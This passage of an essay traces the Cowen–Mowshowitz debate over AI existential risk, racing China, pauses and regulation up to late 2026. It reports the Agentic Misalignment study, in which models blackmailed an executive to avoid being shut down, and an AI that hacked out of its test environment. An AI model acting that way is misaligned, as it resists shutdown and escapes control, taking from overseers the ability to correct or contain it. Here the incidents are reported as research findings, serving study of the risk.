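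Cowen can reply that he is counting more than extinction, since he says the other dangers could deal civilisation a decisive blow even if they don't kill everyone. Such blows are surely more likely than extinction. But as another commenter on Mowshowitz's post noted, a pandemic that killed 99 percent of people wouldn't necessarily be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might recover. If Cowen counts the recoverable disasters that AI might prevent, he also has to count the ones it might cause.

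He could also point out that a single century is too short a period, because AI's risk might come once, whereas the background risk continues. The philosopher David Thorstad has examined how much this matters and, as Harris reports in *Summary*, reached the surprising conclusion that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. If the danger stays high in every later century, humanity is unlikely to last long even if it survives this one.

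With a constant background risk of 0.1 percent a year, civilisation would last about 1,000 more years on average. Removing all risk for one decade would add about ten years. An AI that permanently cut the risk to 0.01 percent a year would raise the average to about 10,000 years. Even if building it carried a 50 percent chance of immediate catastrophe, the average would be 5,000 years, five times as long as without AI.

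This is a good argument against never building AGI, which Mowshowitz and many others who worry about AI also think would be tragic, but it's a poor argument against waiting. At the same background risk, a ten-year delay would lose about 1 percent of the long future that AI might secure. Mowshowitz can also consistently refuse the 50 percent gamble, because he doubts that a ban on AI would last forever, and he may reasonably care more about the people alive today than about the average length of civilisation.

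### Staking everything on one technology

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, had raised a similar question in March 2023. He suggested that refusing a frightening technology can be the more dangerous choice, and compared AI's opponents with the campaigners of the 1970s and 1980s who were certain they were saving the world by fighting nuclear power. Those campaigners made nuclear plants slow and expensive to build, so countries burned more fossil fuels and climate change got worse.

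Alexander agreed with Aaronson about nuclear power and agreed that technology has been a great bet overall. But he replied with the Kelly criterion, a gambling rule for how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet that can be repeated. On an even-money bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, the right stake is 20 percent. A gambler who stakes everything each time will have, on average, about six times the original money after ten rounds, but has a 99.4 percent chance of being broke. A technology that could kill everyone puts everything civilisation has at stake, unlike a meltdown or a bad medicine, which destroys only part of it.

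The rule explains why a good record with ordinary inventions doesn't justify every gamble. It doesn't show that people should refuse to build superintelligence, though, because they can't do so while risking only part of civilisation. Not building it wouldn't keep civilisation safe either, since other risks would still threaten all of it. Alexander recognised this, and found it depressing to imagine a world that never tried to build AI and died of something else a century or two later.

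Mowshowitz and Aaronson are closer than their exchange suggests, and they disagree mainly about how likely AI is to kill everyone. Aaronson wrote that he might accept a risk of up to 2 percent in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. Mowshowitz would accept a higher risk than that for AGI. But he strongly disagrees with Aaronson, who he says considers the existential risks of waiting plausibly greater than those of going ahead.

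### Would a modest AI help?

In early 2024 Cowen discussed these questions with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Mowshowitz published notes on the conversation. Cowen still thought that more intelligence was more likely to reduce existential risk than to increase it. Mowshowitz replied that human intelligence had created most of these risks, since people who had never industrialised wouldn't have had to worry about nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI. He expected more human intelligence to be good on balance, but said the effect of machine intelligence depends on whether people can direct it.

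Mowshowitz also noticed that Cowen expected surprisingly little of AI. Cowen found decades of 10 percent annual economic growth implausible and doubted that successive GPT models would keep getting much more intelligent. Mowshowitz read most of Cowen's remarks as being about a world where AI progress partly fizzles, and he thought Cowen's thinking about that world was excellent.

An AI like that would add less risk, but it would probably remove less too. It could help design vaccines, spot outbreaks early and track asteroids, which might lower the total risk slightly if the AI were very safe. But Cowen considers nuclear war the greatest danger, and that depends mostly on what governments decide. Better science has made nuclear weapons more reliable and could make them cheaper. Cowen asked in the conversation what would happen if cheap energy brought the cost of a bomb down to $50,000.

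Bostrom's argument works because he assumes an AI powerful enough to end other existential risks more or less for good. Cowen can't easily claim that benefit while expecting AI to leave the world fairly normal. According to Mowshowitz, Cowen thought that civilisation might by default slide back to something like the medieval Balkans, with far fewer people, "with or without AI". If so, AI wouldn't remove much of the background risk. Cowen did suggest that a dominant power that stayed good could provide safety, and AI might help to create one. But an AI that could do that would have to be very powerful, and people would have to take the possibility of losing control of it much more seriously.

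### Evidence from AI's record

Cowen's premise that AI can improve science has good support. By 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system had predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Biologists use these predictions in work on drugs and vaccines, and two of AlphaFold's developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Tests of AI agents provide evidence for the other side. For Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 leading models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and knew of no such behaviour in real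 use.

Neither record measures net existential risk. Protein structures help protect people from a pandemic only if someone uses them to develop a drug or vaccine, and the same knowledge could help someone design a weapon. The blackmail tests show that models can choose harmful means their developers didn't intend, but not how often a more capable model would try to take control, or succeed. Estimating the net effect would also require knowing how many catastrophes would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

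## Can AI still be slowed or steered?

Someone could believe that AI adds more existential risk than it removes and still want to build it quickly so that a rival doesn't build it first. In March 2023 Cowen saw no reason to wait if that meant getting a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no prospect of an agreement that would make both the US and China wait. Mowshowitz's fourth disagreement with him is about whether these points are settled.

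Mowshowitz thought that if Americans assumed a deal with China was impossible, they would help make it so, and the race would become faster and less safe. He also doubted that China could make real progress in AI on its own rather than by imitation. He didn't have even a partial plan for international coordination, but nobody had a solution to alignment either, and he wasn't ready to give up on either problem.

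### What it means to race anyway

In a hypothetical whose numbers he explicitly doesn't endorse, Mowshowitz supposes a 50 percent chance that everyone dies if America builds AGI quickly, and a 75 percent chance if America lets China build it. Racing is then the better choice, but it still has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. China's plans may change what America should do, but they don't make AGI any safer.

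The size of the risk matters even to someone who would race, because it affects how hard to look for a third option. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk to 20 percent, and that trying for one and failing would hand China the lead. If p is the chance of getting the treaty, trying is better when

0.8p + 0.25(1 − p) > 0.5

which means p has to be above about 45 percent. If failed talks would cost America its lead only half the time, p has to be above about 29 percent. If talks cost nothing, any chance of success is worth pursuing. So the China argument depends a great deal on how much of the lead America would lose by negotiating, which neither man estimates.

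Mowshowitz also mentions a version in which the risk is 50 percent no matter who builds AGI, but if China wins, the survivors live under totalitarian rule. Cowen's case is strongest here, because someone can then prefer an American AGI without believing that Americans would be better at alignment.

The fifth disagreement is about Cowen's claim that the quiet era is ending anyway. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the coming upheaval might justify a substantial risk of ruin, although Cowen never put it that way. Mowshowitz thinks the argument has some merit, especially since nobody can undo the AI that already exists. But he doesn't expect the end of American dominance to put him in physical danger.

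Wars and depressions usually leave people who can rebuild, so expecting more of them is a reason to risk extinction only if AI would prevent much of the damage. But Cowen expects AI itself to cause a lot of the upheaval.

Cowen had also asked what kind of civilisation turns away from more intelligence. Mowshowitz answered that it was the kind that wants to survive. He would happily make people or their children more intelligent, but he sees that as very different from building alien minds that nobody knows how to control.

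### A crash programme for alignment

Aschenbrenner accepted that America must beat China but thought Cowen was asking the wrong question. He compared the AI debate to the early arguments over Covid, when one loud camp wanted endless lockdowns and another wanted to let the virus spread. He thought the better answer was to develop vaccines as fast as possible and use masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime.

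For AI, he proposed an alignment version of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. It would put the best machine-learning researchers and billions of dollars into the problem, and private funders could pay for it. Meanwhile, AI companies would let independent auditors test powerful models before release. If a model could help build a bioweapon, or survive and spread online by itself, the company wouldn't release it until it passed safety checks.

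Aschenbrenner's case against a halt is more detailed than Cowen's. He argues that an arms agreement is stable only if nobody can gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. America and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret build-up by one wouldn't have overwhelmed the other. With AI, better chips and algorithms make powerful models easier to build every year, so if the leading developers stopped, someone else could soon overtake them.

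Mowshowitz thought a six-month pause in 2023 would achieve little, because companies would use it to prepare a bigger training run. But he was open to a later pause, when there was clear evidence of danger and alignment researchers could use the time better.

He also warned against moving straight from denial to fatalism. As he remembers it, Germany's health minister said that Covid was nothing to worry about, then about two days later said that it was inevitable, and concluded both times that there was nothing to do. Covid was in some sense inevitable, but people could still do many useful things about it.

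Mowshowitz agrees with much of this. In *AI #15*, his round-up from June 2023, he wrote that companies were investing far too little in alignment even if they cared only about short-term profit. But he expected most or perhaps all current techniques to fail on systems much smarter than people, so he had less reason than Aschenbrenner to think money would solve the problem. Aschenbrenner was fairly optimistic and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 percent over 20 years.

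In his March reply, Mowshowitz wanted people to keep looking for ways to coordinate, to understand the problem better and to become better at making decisions generally. That's sensible, but not specific enough to guide government policy. In June he said he would accept partial regulation if it prepared the way for stronger measures.

Aschenbrenner's proposal for self-regulation has had mixed results. By May 2024, Anthropic had a policy of testing its models for dangerous capabilities and pausing training or deployment if its safeguards weren't ready. In *AI #65* (2024), Mowshowitz called most of the policy good on the margin, but he doubted the planned safeguards because users could still get around the restrictions on every major model. According to "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (The Next Web, November 2026), Anthropic dropped its unilateral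 commitments to pause in February 2026. Aschenbrenner's point about arms agreements also applies to companies, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind.

### One dial for all progress

In late May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many executives and researchers at leading AI companies signed it. In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, Cowen suggested that the statement was a publicity stunt that would backfire.

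Most of Cowen's objections were political. He argued that talk of extinction would bring in the national security establishment, which would speed up American AI to keep it ahead. The public would ask why people who were so worried didn't stop working on AI. The signers came mostly from places like California, Seattle and Toronto, and he wondered where the community bankers and car dealers were. The signers also made no recommendations, whereas scientists who saw an asteroid coming would presumably suggest how to deflect it.

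Cowen mentioned in passing that he didn't think AI's current path posed an extinction risk. That is a firmer view than radical agnosticism allows.

Mowshowitz wrote detailed rebuttals to this column and to an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, then deleted them. He thought it was a mistake to answer point by point when arguments from people he respected were so weak. But he briefly defended the statement, because critics kept saying that nobody who built AI believed it could cause extinction, and the list of signers showed otherwise.

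I think he dismissed the column too quickly, if the question is whether Cowen's political advice was any good.

Car dealers are influential in American politics, and Mowshowitz's own round-up quotes a comment about how well they have protected themselves from competition. The warning about national security was also a serious argument, though such a warning can encourage an arms race even if it is true.

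About a week later, Mowshowitz tried to explain Cowen's motives in an essay called *The Dial of Progress*. His theory was that Cowen and Andreessen believe public debate can't handle nuance and has only one dial, which turns all progress up or down together, from housing and energy to AI. Ideally, society would encourage progress nearly everywhere and make a narrow exception for extinction risks. But if that isn't possible, any warning about AI turns the whole dial down, and the resulting rules protect established companies and restrict harmless uses without stopping the real danger. Someone who believed this would cheer for progress in public and leave work on extinction risk to experts and officials behind the scenes.

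His best evidence is an exchange from March 2020. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to let small groups choose to be infected with Covid and then isolate themselves. Cowen said that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". Hanson asked if he meant that people would confuse permission for small groups with calls to let the pandemic spread unchecked, and Cowen said yes.

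Mowshowitz thinks the theory is partly true. Much of the Covid debate turned into a fight between doing more and returning to normal. But people also gradually became more sensible about masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings, and he credits those who kept insisting on such distinctions. If there were only one dial, he would still turn it up, even though that would include AI. He thinks a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions about AI, and that people would feel less need to bet everything on AI if they could build things in other areas.

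He then offered Cowen's side several trades:

- Both sides could openly discuss how far the one-dial theory is true and what would actually reduce the risk.
- People worried about extinction could concentrate on private, targeted efforts, with quiet support from the advocates of progress.
- They could ask less for a slowdown and more for equal investment in solutions. Geoffrey Hinton had suggested spending about as much on preventing disaster as on making AI more capable.
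- They could campaign harder for housing, energy and medicine. In return, the advocates of progress would give those subjects more attention, and politely decline to discuss extinction rather than use bad arguments against it.

One commenter objected that societies had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping technology as a whole. This is a strong objection to the theory, even if slowing them was a poor choice. Self-driving cars are an example within AI. Mowshowitz complained in June 2023 that society treated them as much more dangerous than they were, at a time when companies were releasing chatbots to anyone who wanted one. The commenter added that if humanity can't distinguish between technologies, it should probably slow all of them, since it would have no way to handle the dangerous ones.

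A simpler explanation is that Cowen meant what he wrote. Even if Mowshowitz is right about Cowen's motives, that doesn't refute the column. The essay criticizes "Bulverism" (explaining why people hold a mistaken view without first showing that it's mistaken). Mowshowitz came close to doing this himself when he deleted his rebuttals. He did present his theory as a guess and ask for corrections, but Cowen doesn't seem to have answered it publicly.

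### Did the AI safety movement die?

Cowen wrote in a 2024 Bloomberg column, which also ran in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*, that people would remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement died. He thought the movement had peaked with the March 2023 petition for a six-month pause. Since then, a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer had published a plan emphasising research funding and America's lead over China, and the big AI companies had all released better products.

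Cowen still wanted safe AI. He argued that nobody had worked out the dangers of printing or computers in advance, so it was best to build systems, let people use them and fix problems as they appeared. In Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement* (2024), he said that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement but that safety work would continue.

*Senate AI group punts on regulation* (Lazzaro, 2024) supports part of his account. It reports that the senators put off regulation while urging the government to spend billions on AI. Semafor published a similar judgement of that month's AI summit in Seoul, where many countries were absent and the push for a global agreement seemed to be faltering.

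Mowshowitz replied that "rarely has timing of attempted inception of such a claim been worse". At the time, safety researchers were leaving OpenAI amid a public row, and California's senate had just passed a bill to regulate the most powerful models. (The governor vetoed it that September.) Cowen explained that he had drafted his column before some of the trouble at OpenAI and that his argument didn't depend on it. He told Mowshowitz that he wasn't taking anything back.

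In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, Mowshowitz read the senators' plan as an attempt both to pursue AI's benefits and to limit its risks. He wrote a full reply to Cowen's column but again decided not to publish it. In a short summary, he found it strangest that Cowen still treated a rising stock market as evidence against existential risk. He also objected to fixing problems afterwards. That approach works if people survive the first serious failure, as they did with printing, but Mowshowitz worries that they might not get a second chance with some AI systems.

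Cowen had noted that top scientists weren't publishing models in *Science* or *Nature* that predicted the end of the world. Semafor mentioned that AI researchers had just published a letter in *Science* calling for concrete commitments on AI. A letter isn't a model, so Cowen's statement was literally true, but it was misleading about how worried scientists were.

He also thought Washington would probably replace the many state AI bills with a coordinated federal approach. The most prominent attempt to stop the states failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Mowshowitz discussed the vote in *AI #123* (2025). A movement that loses the argument for a pause can still have many political allies, some of whom care more about children or jobs than about extinction.

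### Where the two men stand in 2026

Cowen has called AI a turning point in history, but his recent forecasts are modest. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he said in a keynote that because of human bottlenecks, AI would raise growth only from about 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment.

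If Cowen is right about growth, slowing AI down a little would cost little. Reaching the higher growth rate a year late would leave income about half a percent lower (1.025/1.02 ≈ 1.005). He could still want to hurry for military reasons, or because he thinks even small gains from AI will help America manage its debt. But it's hard to argue both that AI will change growth so little and that a short delay would be an economic disaster.

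Cowen continues to challenge people who worry about AI risk. In September, Yglesias (2026) reported in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that Cowen wanted them to make forecasts that people could invest in. Yglesias replied that most of the investment advice he had received from them was optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

On Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* (2026), Mowshowitz discussed an AI that had hacked its way out of a test environment. The escape didn't surprise him much, but he was surprised that nobody had told the environment's builders to keep it off the internet and that nobody had checked on the AI for a week. He thought the model would have recognized that its actions didn't serve the user if anyone had asked, but it never considered the question. People can therefore do some steering with ordinary care, even without a treaty or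 a solution to alignment.

### The 2023 claims and later events

Mowshowitz was too dismissive of China. In May 2024 he compared answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked, "This is who we are worried about?" In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka estimated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

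A three-month gap doesn't show whether Chinese developers are leading or copying. If they depend on American work, a slowdown in America would slow them too, but otherwise America could lose its lead within months. DeepSeek has published training methods that developers elsewhere have adopted, so imitation is at most part of the reason the gap is small. Raschka's estimate also leaves out models that companies haven't released. Still, Cowen's worry about losing the lead looks more reasonable now than Mowshowitz made it sound in 2023.

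The claim that nobody will even consider slowing down has held up less well. Day (2026) reported in September, in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written an essay warning of AI's risks. Amodei asked AI companies, including his own, to slow down (EconoTimes, *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, 2026). Goertzel (2026) notes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the proposal, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously.

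The companies' appeal does not by itself slow AI development, though. The White House pushed back, and China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). Cowen would have predicted roughly these reactions. American companies may be willing to slow down together, but their government wants to stay ahead and China suspects a trick.

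On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. America and China are both G20 members, so the forum is suitable, but the compact is still a proposal and those four subjects don't include a limit on how powerful AI may become.

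Aschenbrenner suggested that China might be interested in such a deal because the Communist Party could see AI as a threat to its power. Both countries would also need a way to catch cheating. A commenter on Mowshowitz's dial essay, who worked on AI chips, pointed out that one Dutch company, ASML, made all of the most advanced chipmaking machines. That makes it possible to monitor the supply of AI chips, but only until the major powers can build such machines themselves.
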